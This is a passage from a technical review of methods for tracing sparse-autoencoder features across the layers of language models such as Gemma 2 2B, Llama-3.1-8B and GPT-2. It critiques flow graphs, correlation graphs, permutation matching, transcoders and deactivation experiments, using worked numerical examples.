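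They also give no count of failures, meaning graphs whose early features had no connection with the effects of steering. For a proper test, one could build graphs for, say, fifty features, write down the off-topic theme that each graph suggests, and only then steer strongly and compare the number of correct predictions with the number after shuffling the graphs among the features. Feature 12904, described by Chalnev and colleagues, would make a good test case. It fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years. That effect depends on what usually comes next in a text, and it isn't clear why a search through earlier layers for similar directions would find it.

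### The wedding graph

The third graph starts from 12/res/4230, a feature for weddings and marriage ceremonies. Its features in the early layers concern official meetings and agreements, and those in the second half of the model concern weddings. Laptev and colleagues saw more ceremony-related words when they steered with the graph. They suggest that these words come from the official theme in the early layers, since marriage is an official procedure.

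This can be compared with a direct measurement by Chalnev and colleagues, who steered with the same feature's decoder direction and listed the ten layer-12 features whose activation rose most. Feature 13243, for wedding invitations and venue planning, came first with an increase of 2.42, and 4230 itself was second with 2.35. Below them were features for marriage, visiting relatives, female family members, famous couples and, last, events and gatherings. Two had no clear pattern, and none concerned agreements or official business.

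Layers 3 and 4 are therefore not needed to explain the ceremonies, because the feature's own description already includes them and steering with the feature mostly produced text that fits that description. The graph may still be right about the history of the direction, but that history doesn't improve the prediction in this case.

### Do linked features fire together?

All three graphs come from comparing directions, without any text. Laptev and colleagues checked separately whether a feature and its predecessors are active on the same tokens. They drew 250 samples from each of four datasets: general web pages (FineWeb), short synthetic stories (TinyStories), mathematical texts (AutoMathText) and Python code from GitHub. From each sample they took five random tokens, excluding the marker at the start of a text, for a total of 5,000 tokens.

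For every residual feature active on one of these tokens, at every layer, they checked which of its three matched predecessors were also active. The eight possible combinations are the origin groups. "From MLP" means that only the MLP predecessor was active, "From RES and MLP" means that only the previous residual feature and the MLP predecessor were active, and "From nowhere" means that none of the three was active.

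They then tested whether similarity scores differ between the groups, as they should if a high score goes with shared activity. For each pair of groups, in each dataset and layer, they ran a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the scores of both groups together and checks whether one group ranks higher more consistently than expected by chance. They counted a difference as statistically significant when $p < 0.001$.

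The plotted distributions support the idea. Features in "From MLP" have high MLP scores and low residual scores, and those in "From RES" look different. The test results are harder to interpret. "From MLP" and "From MLP and ATT" differ only in whether the attention predecessor is active, and their attention scores differed in 100% of the tests. But their residual scores also differed in 67% and their MLP scores in 72%, even though those predecessors are equally active in both groups. Laptev and colleagues describe scores as indistinguishable in such cases, which doesn't match these percentages.

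Part of the reason may be that the test detects very small differences when the groups are large. With 1,000 features in each group, $p$ falls below 0.001 once a random member of one group outranks a random member of the other about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The features also aren't independent observations. A feature's three scores depend only on the dictionaries, so a feature that fires on a hundred tokens can be counted a hundred times with the same scores. The share of tests passed shows that scores and shared activity are related, but not how well a score predicts whether two linked features will fire together.

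"From nowhere" was the largest group in Gemma. On many tokens, an active feature had no active match in any of the three dictionaries, so a lineage is not a record of what happened on a given token. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features fire sporadically, or that the matching went wrong. There are further possibilities:

- The predecessor's direction was present but just under its JumpReLU threshold.
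- Several earlier features produced the target together, so that the single best match was not among them. As Droste and colleagues found in Pythia, strong effects often come from features with low similarity to their target.
- The best match was off and a close runner-up was on. When Laptev and colleagues accepted any of the five most similar features as a predecessor, they found many more active ones, although a search with five chances will also succeed more often by accident.

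The mix of groups changes with depth, and the team divides the model roughly into three ranges. In layers 0 to 5, "From nowhere" and "From RES" reflect an early stage without much order. Layers 6 to 15 are fairly stable. From layer 16 on, "From RES" rises, while "From MLP" rises briefly around layer 18 and then declines, which they take to mean that the late layers form fewer new features. The particle-physics graph fits this pattern, since its first nodes are odd and its last major MLP entry is at layer 17.

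A feature can belong to different groups on different tokens. A feature found in "From ATT" on one token had a probability of 0.45 of appearing in "From RES and ATT" on another, and most groups had a high probability of overlapping with "From nowhere". Laptev and colleagues accept that one would need to estimate the most probable groups for each feature, but they haven't done this for the features in their graphs. These estimates would help with the disputed feature at layer 7. They expect newborn features in the groups without an active residual predecessor and processed features in the groups that combine the residual stream with a block, so one could count how often 6/res/2452 is active when 7/res/16335 fires.

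### The same check on Llama

To see whether these patterns are specific to Gemma, Laptev and colleagues repeated the co-activation check on Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention dictionaries | Trained by Laptev and colleagues | Llama Scope |
| Groups with an active attention predecessor | Rare | Common |
| Spread across the eight groups | Uneven | More uniform |
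| Approximate layer ranges | 0–5, 6–15, 16–25 | 0–8, 9–16, 17–31 |
| Separation of groups by similarity score | Clear | Slightly weaker |
| Flow graphs built | Yes | No |

They regard the three ranges of layers in both models as some support for their analysis, and connect them with 2023 work on single neurons by Gurnee and others, which divided a model into its first 20%, next 40% and last 40% of layers. Gemma fits this division well, with ranges that make up 23%, 38% and 38% of its layers, while Llama's make up 28%, 25% and 47%. In both models, more features clearly come from the previous residual stream in the late layers.

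The attention results differ much more between the two models. The main text still suggests that attention plays a small role in both. In the appendix, the team instead suspects that its own attention dictionaries are flawed and expects the Llama distribution to be more accurate. The appendix's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the difference between the models.

Separate work gives reason to suspect attention dictionaries in general. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that attention outputs effectively use about 60% of the available dimensions, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream, in several model families including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. An SAE normally starts training with random directions, many of which then lie largely outside the part of the space that attention uses. Features that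 start there tend to end up dead, which the paper defines as never firing over 10 million tokens. Of a million features trained on Llama's attention output, 87% were dead. Starting the features inside the used part of the space and changing the optimiser brought this below 1%.

Laptev and colleagues trained their Gemma dictionaries before this remedy was public, so they may well have lost many features this way. The search for the most similar direction can still select a dead feature, but that feature can never be an active predecessor. Each dead feature also leaves fewer working ones to describe what attention wrote. A count of dead features at each layer would show how serious the problem is.

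Llama Scope is an imperfect standard too. Wang and colleagues found that its attention dictionaries also have more dead features than its residual-stream ones. Its share of attention predecessors also depends on its design, because He and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 50 features fire per token at every position. A dictionary with fewer active attention features would yield fewer attention predecessors, even if attention did the same work in both models. The real share in Gemma is probably higher than the published one, but the Llama figure can't be used to correct it.

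The particle-physics graph may therefore lack attention features only because the dictionaries missed them. A concept such as the Standard Model often takes several words to express, so it would be surprising if it formed over 26 layers without any information from earlier tokens.

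## Do other ways of linking features give the same graph?

An edge in a flow graph means two dictionaries contain nearly the same direction. Researchers have also linked features across layers using other rules, which need different inputs and give the edges different meanings.

| Rule | What it needs | What an edge means |
|---|---|---|
| Closest decoder direction (flow graph) | Two dictionaries | The features add nearly the same vector |
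| Correlated activations | Two dictionaries and millions of tokens | The features are active on the same tokens |
| One-to-one matching | Two dictionaries of equal size | The pair belongs to the best overall pairing |
| Earlier decoder with later encoder | Transcoders at both layers | The earlier feature's output raises or lowers the later feature's activation |
| Attribution on a prompt | The model, its dictionaries and one prompt | The earlier feature contributed to the later one on that prompt |
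| Shared dictionary | A new dictionary trained on several layers | No edge is necessary, because one feature spans the layers |

### Features that fire together

Balcells and colleagues built their graph from activations in GPT-2 small. It has 24,576 features at each of 12 layers, or about 300,000 nodes. Pairing each feature with every feature in the next layer gives more than 6 billion candidate edges. They ran 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, through the model and scored each pair in four ways.

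The Pearson correlation uses activation strengths. If the earlier feature has strength $u_t$ on token $t$, the later one has $d_t$, and $\bar u$ and $\bar d$ are their averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)(d_t-\bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)^2\,\sum_t (d_t-\bar d)^2}}$$

The other three measures only use whether a feature is active, which the team defined as reaching at least 20% of its highest recorded activation. If the earlier feature is active on $n_u$ tokens, the later one on $n_d$, and both on $n_{ud}$, then

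$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u+n_d-n_{ud}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_d}$$

Suppose an earlier feature fires on the word "evidence" 100 times, and a later one fires only on the 20 of those tokens that appear in text about a court case. Necessity is 20/20 = 1, because the later feature never fires without the earlier one. Sufficiency and the Jaccard score are both 20/100 = 0.2. If the features are rare and always fire at the same strength, the Pearson correlation is about $\sqrt{1 \times 0.2} = 0.45$. Comparing necessity with sufficiency shows which feature is more general. A flow graph can't show this, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions.

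This approach needs a lot of text. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together on ten tokens or fewer. Repeating the Pearson calculation with 100 million tokens changed the scores by only 0.00019 on average. But most scores are close to zero, so we can learn little from this average about the few pairs strong enough to become edges.

### Why so many features seem to vanish

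Balcells and colleagues say that a feature "passes through" if its Pearson correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. A feature with no such match in the next layer "disappears", and one with no such match in the previous layer "appears". By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. The team suggests that early layers may build up features that the model drops after using them.

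The threshold explains part of this. A member of the team chose it by looking at pairs with a given score, judging whether their error-prone GPT-3.5 descriptions meant the same thing, and raising or lowering the score accordingly. A correlation of 0.95 is also a very strict requirement when a feature splits. In the "evidence" example, the correlation is 0.45, so a feature that became more specific is counted as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

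Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, using an uncentred version of the Pearson correlation that is almost the same for rare features. If a second dictionary splits a feature's tokens between several features with the same decoder direction, the correlation with each part is $\sqrt{m_i/m}$, where $m_i/m$ is that part's share of the original feature's squared activation. An even split in two gives 0.71 for each half. To reach 0.95, one part would need about 90% of the squared activation. The cosine similarity is 1 for any split, so a flow graph would show the direction continuing where the correlation graph shows it ending.

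The two kinds of graph also lead to opposite conclusions about the late layers. Laptev and colleagues found that more features come from the previous residual stream there, and concluded that these layers form fewer new features. In the correlation graph, the late layers have the most turnover. The model, the dictionaries and the linking rule all differ, so it's unclear which causes the disagreement. Running the correlation method on Gemma 2 2B with the dictionaries Laptev and colleagues used would help isolate the effect of the linking rule.

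### Logic gates and communities

A correlation graph can also show several earlier features acting together. Balcells and colleagues looked for later features with exactly two neighbours whose necessity or sufficiency was at least 0.999.

- **AND pattern (necessity).** 2/20513 responds to mentions of Estonia. Its two neighbours in layer 1 respond to places in the Baltic region and to names connected with Estonia.
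- **OR pattern (sufficiency).** 1/17435 responds to the term "Life". One of its neighbours in layer 0 responds to organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other to terms such as MetLife Stadium and Half-Life.

These patterns are weaker than logic gates. If both necessity scores are 0.999, both earlier features are active on at least 99.8% of the tokens where the later one is. An AND gate also requires the later feature to be active whenever both earlier ones are, and necessity doesn't measure that. The Estonia feature could continue the second neighbour, with the Baltic feature active because Estonia is a Baltic country. Checking this would require joint token counts for all three features, but the graph only stores scores for pairs.

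The team then searched for larger groups with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for sets of nodes with more edges among themselves than expected by chance. Many of the resulting communities are chains of nearly identical features, one per layer, but others branch. In one branching community, a layer-2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a layer-4 feature responds to it only in court cases.

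In the three communities that the team illustrates, features from the same layer have cosine similarities of at least 0.75, although the algorithm didn't use the features' directions. So in tight groups like these, features that fire together also seem to point the same way. A less coherent community, which the team found with a related algorithm, combines the names Allen and Adams. The results also depend on the edge threshold and on whether the edges have weights.

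### Did the missing features end up in the error?

When Balcells and colleagues looked for the vanished features in the next SAE's error, they proceeded as follows:

1. Find the tokens on which a feature reaches at least 10% of its maximum activation.
2. Rebuild the next layer's stream with that layer's SAE, and subtract the result from the real stream to get the error.
3. Measure how much of the error lies along the earlier feature's decoder direction.
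4. Plot this amount against the feature's activation.

If the next layer's SAE had missed a feature, the error along the feature's direction should grow with the feature's activation. The team saw no such growth and concluded that the features no longer exist in the next layer, possibly because they split or merged.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. It covers features whose necessity was below 0.4 with every feature in the next layer, which includes merged features but not split ones. If a feature that fires on 20 tokens merges into a broader one that fires on 100, necessity is only 0.2, so the feature counts as gone. But the next SAE can rebuild the old feature's direction through the broader feature, leaving little of it in the error. The SAE could also rebuild the direction from several unrelated features. A small error therefore shows that the SAE accounts for the direction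 in some way, and the direction may well still be in the stream. One could check this by measuring the next layer's stream itself along the old direction.

### One partner for every feature

Two of the researchers behind flow graphs had earlier tried a stricter rule. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, assume that neighbouring dictionaries contain much the same features in a different order. They look for the permutation $P$, or reordering, that brings the two sets of decoder directions as close together as possible:

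$$P^{(A\to B)} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left\lVert W^{(A)}_{dec,\,i,:} - P\,W^{(B)}_{dec,\,i,:}\right\rVert^2$$

For vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ of length 1, $\lVert \mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}$, so the pairing with the smallest total squared distance also has the highest total cosine similarity. Standard algorithms find this pairing without using any text data.

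Suppose two later features have these similarities to two earlier ones:

| | Earlier feature A | Earlier feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Later feature 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Later feature 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

A flow graph links both later features to A, which is correct if A has split. The permutation must also pair one of them with B. Pairing 1 with A and 2 with B gives a total similarity of 1.25, and the reverse gives 1.00, so the permutation matches feature 2 with B at a similarity of 0.30, even though feature 2 is much more similar to A.

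One-to-one matching cannot represent births or deaths either. When the dictionaries are the same size, it gives every feature one predecessor and one successor, so Gemma 2 2B would have 16,384 lineages that all run from layer 0 to layer 25. The only sign of a new feature is a large distance between it and its assigned partner. Balagansky and colleagues found that pairs with large distances tended to have unrelated descriptions, and they accept that some features have no one-to-one match.

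In return, the matching covers every feature in both dictionaries. Each lineage is the same whether one follows it forward or backward, and lineages never merge.

The version that worked best also uses the JumpReLU thresholds. The length of the activation vectors changes from layer to layer, and the thresholds change with it. The team therefore multiplies each decoder direction by its feature's threshold and divides the encoder direction by the same number, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. They call this folding. For two features with thresholds $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ and cosine similarity $c$, the squared distance between the folded decoder directions is

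$$\theta_a^2+\theta_b^2-2\,\theta_a\theta_b\,c$$

For a feature with threshold 2, a candidate with similarity 0.9 and threshold 4 is at a squared distance of 4 + 16 − 14.4 = 5.6, and one with similarity 0.5 and threshold 2 is at 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. Folding picks the second candidate even though the first has the higher similarity, so two rules that both compare decoder directions can produce different edges.

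A language model compared the descriptions of matched features in Gemma 2 and found almost no pairs with the same meaning in the first layers, and more after about layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries. Those with public descriptions average 141 active features per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When the researchers chose dictionaries with more similar averages, the matches explained more of the next layer's variance. Flow graphs built on the dictionaries with public descriptions have the same problem, which may contribute to the odd entries in the early layers of the particle-physics graph.

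### From a decoder to an encoder

Cosine similarity between decoders shows whether two features add the same vector. To learn whether one feature switches on another, one has to compare what the earlier feature adds with what the later feature responds to. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, do this with transcoders, which imitate an MLP block with a wide, sparse network. An active transcoder feature adds its decoder direction to the stream, multiplied by its strength $z$. A later feature multiplies the stream by its encoder direction. The earlier feature's direct contribution on the same token is therefore

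$$z\,\left(\mathbf{f}_{dec}\cdot\mathbf{f}'_{enc}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{f}'_{enc}$ is the later feature's encoder direction. Only $z$ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes a connection that holds for every input.

Take the later feature to have decoder direction (1, 0) and encoder direction (1, −0.75), like the crosstalk example from the start of this report:

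| Earlier decoder direction | Cosine similarity to the later decoder | Contribution per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.75 |

A flow graph with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the second edge, although that earlier feature has no effect on the later one. It would drop the third and fourth edges, even though one of those earlier features activates the later feature and the other suppresses it.

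The method also follows attention. Part of a feature's activation can come from an earlier token through an attention head, and Dunefsky and colleagues compute that part from the head's attention score and its weights. They treat the scores as given, so they don't explain why the head attended to that token, but their method does find links that the particle-physics graph lacks.

They tested the method by trying to work out what some features in GPT-2 small do without looking at the text that activates them. They traced the contributions to feature 355 of the layer-8 transcoder back to features for semicolons, opening brackets, years such as 1973, and surnames. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in lists of citations, and the examples that activated it most confirmed this. A similarity search could easily miss these links, because a surname feature or a semicolon feature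 has no reason to point in the same direction as a citation feature.

A large dot product can connect two features that are never active on the same text. The dot product also captures only the earlier feature's direct effect on the later one, and leaves out any effect through the MLP features in between. A transcoder only approximates its MLP, so an edge may describe the approximation more accurately than it describes the model.

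### Graphs for a single prompt, and shared dictionaries

Other researchers start from a single prompt and ask which features produced the model's answer. The best-known examples are the sparse feature circuits of Marks and others, which *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) describes as causal graphs of SAE features across all the layers of a model. Researchers can measure an edge's weight by changing the earlier feature and rerunning the model, or estimate it as $z \cdot \partial z'/\partial z$, where $z$ is the earlier feature's strength and $\partial z'/\partial z$ is the rate at which the later feature's strength $z'$ responds to it.

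With an MLP between the features, that rate depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate some later feature. From one prompt, we can't tell whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without affecting the later feature. Averaging over many prompts would give the general tendency but lose the information about each prompt.

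Cao and colleagues analysed a circuit in this way for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It leads from Dallas to Texas, then through features about government and courts to Austin. These concepts differ, so a search for similar directions would probably not find this chain. A flow graph from the Dallas feature would mainly show other versions of that feature. The drawback of circuits is that a single one may contain hundreds of features, which researchers often sort into groups by hand.

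The attribution graphs that Ameisen and others at Anthropic published in 2025 are also specific to a prompt. They use cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A direction that persists through ten layers then doesn't need a new feature at each layer, so the graph has fewer edges that only link copies of the same feature.

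Crosscoders go further and learn one dictionary for several layers. Each feature has a single activation strength and a separate decoder direction for every layer, so features don't need to be matched across layers. But the single activation strength means that a feature can't fire on different tokens at different layers. If "evidence" becomes "evidence in court" two layers later, the crosscoder needs two features, and the relation between them again has to be worked out. Crosscoders also require new training, because existing single-layer SAEs can't be converted into them.

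### Two papers disagree about cosine similarity

Balcells and colleagues tried decoder cosine similarity early on and dropped it because the results were unpromising, though they give no numbers. They doubted the method because the residual stream might represent concepts differently from layer to layer, and because comparing weights ignores the text that the model processes. They thought that geometry might still be useful when combined with activation statistics.

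Laptev and colleagues report the opposite. They took the SAEs for the residual stream after layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, computed feature strengths at layer 14, assigned each strength to a matched layer-15 feature, and rebuilt the layer-15 stream with that layer's decoder directions. Then they measured the explained variance, the share of the real stream's variance that the rebuilt version captures. Choosing the single most similar decoder direction explained more variance than using permutations or any of several variants that weighted the links or allowed more than one.

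This is a narrow result, from one pair of layers, and the measure favours cosine similarity. Suppose a layer-14 feature with direction $\mathbf{f}$ has strength $z$, and the test replaces it with a layer-15 direction $\mathbf{d}$. If the stream hardly changes between the layers, the squared error is

$$\lVert z\mathbf{f}-z\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 = 2z^2(1-\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

The error is smallest when the cosine similarity is largest. Apart from overlaps between active features and whatever layer 15 adds, the test therefore measures what the rule maximises, and a permutation can only do as well or worse on each feature because it has fewer matches to choose from. The test also never runs the layer-15 encoder, so it doesn't check whether the matched feature is active on the same tokens, which is the property Balcells and colleagues cared about.

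Explained variance is also easy to score well on because the residual stream changes so little from one late layer to the next that a high score there doesn't require correct links. Balagansky and colleagues compared their matching with reusing the previous layer's reconstruction unchanged. The two performed about equally in the later layers, and matching did worse in the early ones.

Cao and colleagues tested the rules differently. For each rule, they sampled 100 matched pairs, had a language model describe each feature from the tokens that activate it, and checked whether the two descriptions were similar. Their own rule represents a feature by the model's internal states in the contexts where it fires most strongly, and matches it to the feature whose contexts are most similar. The table shows the share of pairs judged similar.

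| Rule | GPT-2 small, residual stream, layers 5 and 6 | Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs, layers 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar contexts | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Closest decoder direction | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| One-to-one matching | 55.6% | 17.2% |
| Attribution patching | 8.6% | 27.2% |

In the GPT-2 column, cosine similarity did nearly as well as a rule based on activations, which makes it harder to attribute the disagreement to the choice of model. The dictionaries may be part of the explanation, since Cao and colleagues trained their own and Balcells and colleagues used older public ones. It may also be easier to link features between one pair of middle layers than in GPT-2's early layers.

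Cosine similarity's poor result in the Gemma column (20.4%) doesn't apply to the edges of flow graphs, because that column compares the outputs of two different MLPs, while flow graphs compare MLP outputs with the residual stream. Each MLP adds only its own contribution, so there is little reason to expect the next one to write the same direction again.

This test is itself biased towards rules based on activating tokens, because its descriptions are based on those tokens too. It is also unfair to attribution patching, which searches for causes rather than counterparts. In the same GPT-2 experiment, explained variance was nearly the same for attribution patching (0.9863) and cosine similarity (0.9866), even though their shares of similar pairs were 8.6% and 66.2%.

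Both teams can be right, because cosine similarity finds the later feature with the most similar decoder direction, while correlation finds the one that fires on the same tokens. The co-activation check by Laptev and colleagues suggests that features with similar directions often fire together, but it doesn't show that the two methods agree for a particular feature. They don't have to agree, since Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even SAEs with perfect reconstruction can contain features with identical decoder directions that never fire together, and features with perpendicular decoder directions that always fire together.

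They also show how the two measures combine. If the model's output depends linearly on the activation, the similarity between two features' effects on the output is

$$s_{caus} = \rho_{act}\cdot\cos_M(\mathbf{d}_j,\mathbf{d}_k)$$

where $\rho_{act}$ is the uncentred correlation of their activations and $\cos_M$ is the cosine similarity between the output changes that their directions produce. Two features that rarely fire together therefore can't have similar effects overall, however close their directions are. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for SAEs at the same position, and extending it to neighbouring layers is only approximately valid because the layer in between also changes the stream. Even so, it is a reason to require both kinds of evidence before calling two features the same.

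The most useful experiment would find the best match for every feature in a pair of neighbouring dictionaries, first by cosine similarity and then by correlation, and count how often the two methods pick the same feature at each level of cosine similarity. This would take little compute. If the methods nearly always agree above 0.9 and rarely below 0.5, a flow graph could keep its strong edges without running any text through the model, and use activations to check only the weak ones, such as the edge into layer 7 of the particle-physics graph.

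## Does removing a matched earlier feature switch off the later one?

Two features can write nearly the same vector and fire on the same tokens without either affecting the other, for instance when both respond to a third feature. Testing whether an edge in a flow graph is causal therefore requires removing the earlier feature while the model runs and measuring the effect on the later one. Laptev and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 2B and found that removing the matched earlier feature could weaken the later one or switch it off, but the later feature often stayed active even when none of its matched sources was left.

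### The deactivation test

The team took 35 texts from FineWeb and picked five random tokens in each. For each token, they sampled up to 25 of the features active in the residual stream after each of layers 6, 12 and 18. This gave 13,106 features out of a possible 13,125, so nearly every combination of token and layer had at least 25 active features. For each feature, they checked which matched predecessors were active on the same token, and they skipped the "From nowhere" cases, where there was no active predecessor to remove.

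To remove a predecessor, they edited the activation at its position (the previous stream, the MLP output or the attention output):

$$\mathbf{h}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_t + (r-1)\,(\mathbf{a}_t\cdot \mathbf{V}^{\mathsf T})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the activation on token $t$, the columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are the decoder directions of the features to change, $\mathbf{a}_t$ lists their activation strengths, and $r$ is the rescaling coefficient. For one feature with direction $\mathbf{v}$ and strength 10, $r=1$ changes nothing, $r=0.5$ subtracts $5\mathbf{v}$, $r=0$ subtracts $10\mathbf{v}$, removing the feature, and $r=2$ adds $10\mathbf{v}$. They edited only the activation on the token where they had found the later feature, then checked whether that feature was still active at the end of the layer.

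They compared four ways of choosing the predecessor:

| Rule | What the team removed |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | The feature with the most similar decoder direction |
| Top 5 | The five most similar features (the predecessor counts as active if any of the five is) |
| Random | One feature drawn at random from the five most similar |
| Permutation | The feature's partner under one-to-one matching |

They used two measures. The successful deactivation rate is the number of later features that switched off, divided by the number that had an active predecessor. The activation change of a later feature $i$ is

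$$1 - \frac{z_i^{\text{new}}}{z_i^{\text{old}}}$$

which is 0 if its strength stays the same, 1 if it switches off, and negative if it gets stronger.

### An example that separates the two measures

Suppose the predecessor has strength 10 and decoder direction $\mathbf{f}$, and the later feature has encoder direction $\mathbf{f}'_{enc}$. Removing the predecessor subtracts $10\,\mathbf{f}$ from the stream, which lowers the later feature's raw value by $10\,(\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{f}'_{enc})$. If this dot product is 0.8, the later feature was active at 12 with a threshold of 3, and attention and the MLP do not respond to the edit, then

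$$12 - 10\times 0.8 = 4$$

The result is still above the threshold, so the feature stays on and the test counts as a failure. The activation change is 1 − 4/12 = 0.67, meaning the feature lost two thirds of its strength.

With a threshold of 5 instead of 3, the same removal would have switched the feature off, and the activation change would have risen from 0.67 to 1. Conversely, a small loss can switch off a feature that is barely on. At strength 3.2 with a threshold of 3, a loss of 0.3 is enough, and the removal counts as a complete success on both measures even though the predecessor supplied only about 9% of the raw value. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how far the later features are above their thresholds. Measuring the share of the raw value lost, before the threshold applies, would avoid this.

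The effect of the removal depends on the later feature's encoder direction, but the similarity score compares $\mathbf{f}$ with that feature's decoder direction. In every row of the next table, the earlier decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the later one is (1, 0), so the similarity is always 0.8. Only the later encoder direction changes.

| Later encoder direction | Dot product with (0.8, 0.6) | Raw value after removal | Outcome at threshold 3 | Activation change |
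|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75) | 0.35 | 8.5 | stays on | 0.29 |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 4 | stays on | 0.67 |
| (1, 0.75) | 1.25 | −0.5 | switches off | 1 |

All three encoders have a dot product of 1 with the later feature's own decoder direction, so they detect that feature equally well. The effect of removal also depends on the predecessor's strength. If its strength were 5 instead of 10, removing it in the second row would leave the later feature at 8. The predecessor's strength changes from token to token while the similarity score stays fixed, so the same edge can correspond to a strong effect in one sentence and a negligible one in the next.

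### What happened in Gemma

In the success rates that Laptev and colleagues plot, removing a random one of the five closest matches switched off far fewer later features than removing the closest. They take this as confirmation that the closest match carries causal information. For predecessors in the MLP and attention outputs, removing all five candidates worked about as well as removing only the closest. The two methods differed mainly where a residual predecessor was active together with one from a block, which suggests that a single match per position misses some sources in those cases.

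The random pick is a demanding comparison because all five candidates resemble the later feature. But the experiment also needs a control that removes an unrelated feature of similar strength. Without it, we can't tell how many later features, particularly those barely above their thresholds, would have switched off after any edit of the same size. The four rules also differ in which predecessors they count as active. Since the success rate includes only features with an active predecessor, each rule's rate covers a different set of features.

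Residual predecessors had the most influence of the three kinds. The team attributes this to the residual stream's role as the main channel between layers. A simpler reason may also be that when a feature has been in the stream for several layers, most of its strength is already there when the next layer begins, and that layer's blocks only add to it.

Removing one predecessor had less effect when others were also active, and in most cases the later feature switched off only after all of them were removed. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the mixed groups behave like circuits, but simple addition would produce the same pattern. Suppose the previous stream supplies 7 of a later feature's 12 units and the MLP supplies 5, with a threshold of 3. Removing the first leaves 5 and removing the second leaves 7, so the feature survives either removal even though the two sources don't interact. Testing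 for an interaction would require checking whether the drop from removing both differs from the sum of the two separate drops.

Another of their observations is better evidence of an interaction. When a residual predecessor was active together with an MLP or attention predecessor, removing the residual one switched off the MLP or attention predecessor about as often as it switched off the later feature. So the MLP or attention feature sometimes depended on the residual feature, as Droste and colleagues also found in Pythia.

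They also varied $r$. As $r$ fell below 1, the activation change grew nonlinearly, which they interpret as a sign that other pathways still carry the information. The threshold alone could produce this nonlinearity. In the worked example with a threshold of 7, the later feature is at 8 when $r=0.5$, an activation change of 0.33. At $r=0.25$ its raw value is 6, so it switches off and the change jumps to 1. Averaging many such features with different thresholds gives a smooth nonlinear curve, even if every feature has only one source.

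Finally, they measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Reducing the predecessors raised the loss more in groups that combined the residual stream with the MLP than in the group with only a residual predecessor. They take this as a sign that the MLP plays a critical role. However, they rescaled all the available predecessors at once, so the edits to the mixed groups changed two or three features instead of one, and larger edits would probably do more damage anyway.

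### Why a later feature can survive

In many cases, a later feature was about as likely to remain active with no active match in any of the three dictionaries as to switch off. Laptev and colleagues read these survivors as evidence of causes that their method misses. The possible causes depend on where the removed feature was, because the layer does different amounts of work after each removal:

| Position of the removed feature | What the layer still computes afterwards |
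|---|---|
| MLP output | Nothing, since the edit goes straight into the stream |
| Attention output | The MLP, which reads the changed stream |
| Previous residual stream | Attention and then the MLP, which both read the changed stream |

For an MLP predecessor, the calculation in the worked example is therefore exact. If the later feature stays active after the predecessor is removed, the rest of its strength must come from the previous residual stream, the attention output, the other MLP features or the part of the MLP output that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

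One cause of failure is a second copy of the matched feature in the previous stream. Suppose that stream contains two features of strength 7, each with a dot product of 0.8 with the later encoder. Together they contribute 11.2 of the later feature's 12 units. Removing either one leaves it at 6.4, and removing both leaves it at 0.8, which is below the threshold of 3. The flow graph links only the closer of the two, so the test would record a failure even though the linked feature supplies nearly half of the later feature's units. The top-5 rule catches some of these duplicates.

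Attention can also bring the information back from other tokens. The team edited only the token under study, so a particle-physics feature on earlier words in the sentence was still there for attention to copy. A good attention dictionary would show this as an active attention predecessor. Such predecessors were rare in Gemma, and the team suspects that its attention SAEs are at fault. Some of the features that stayed active with no matched source may therefore have an attention source that the dictionary missed.

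The MLP's response is harder to predict because the MLP is nonlinear. Removing a feature from the stream can make the MLP stop writing a related direction, which adds to the loss, or write more of it, which offsets the loss.

The SAE may also underestimate how much of a direction is present. If the stream contains 12 units of a direction and the SAE assigns 10 of them to the predecessor, setting $r=0$ removes 10 and leaves 2. In the worked example, those 2 units would keep the later feature 1.6 higher than it would be without the direction.

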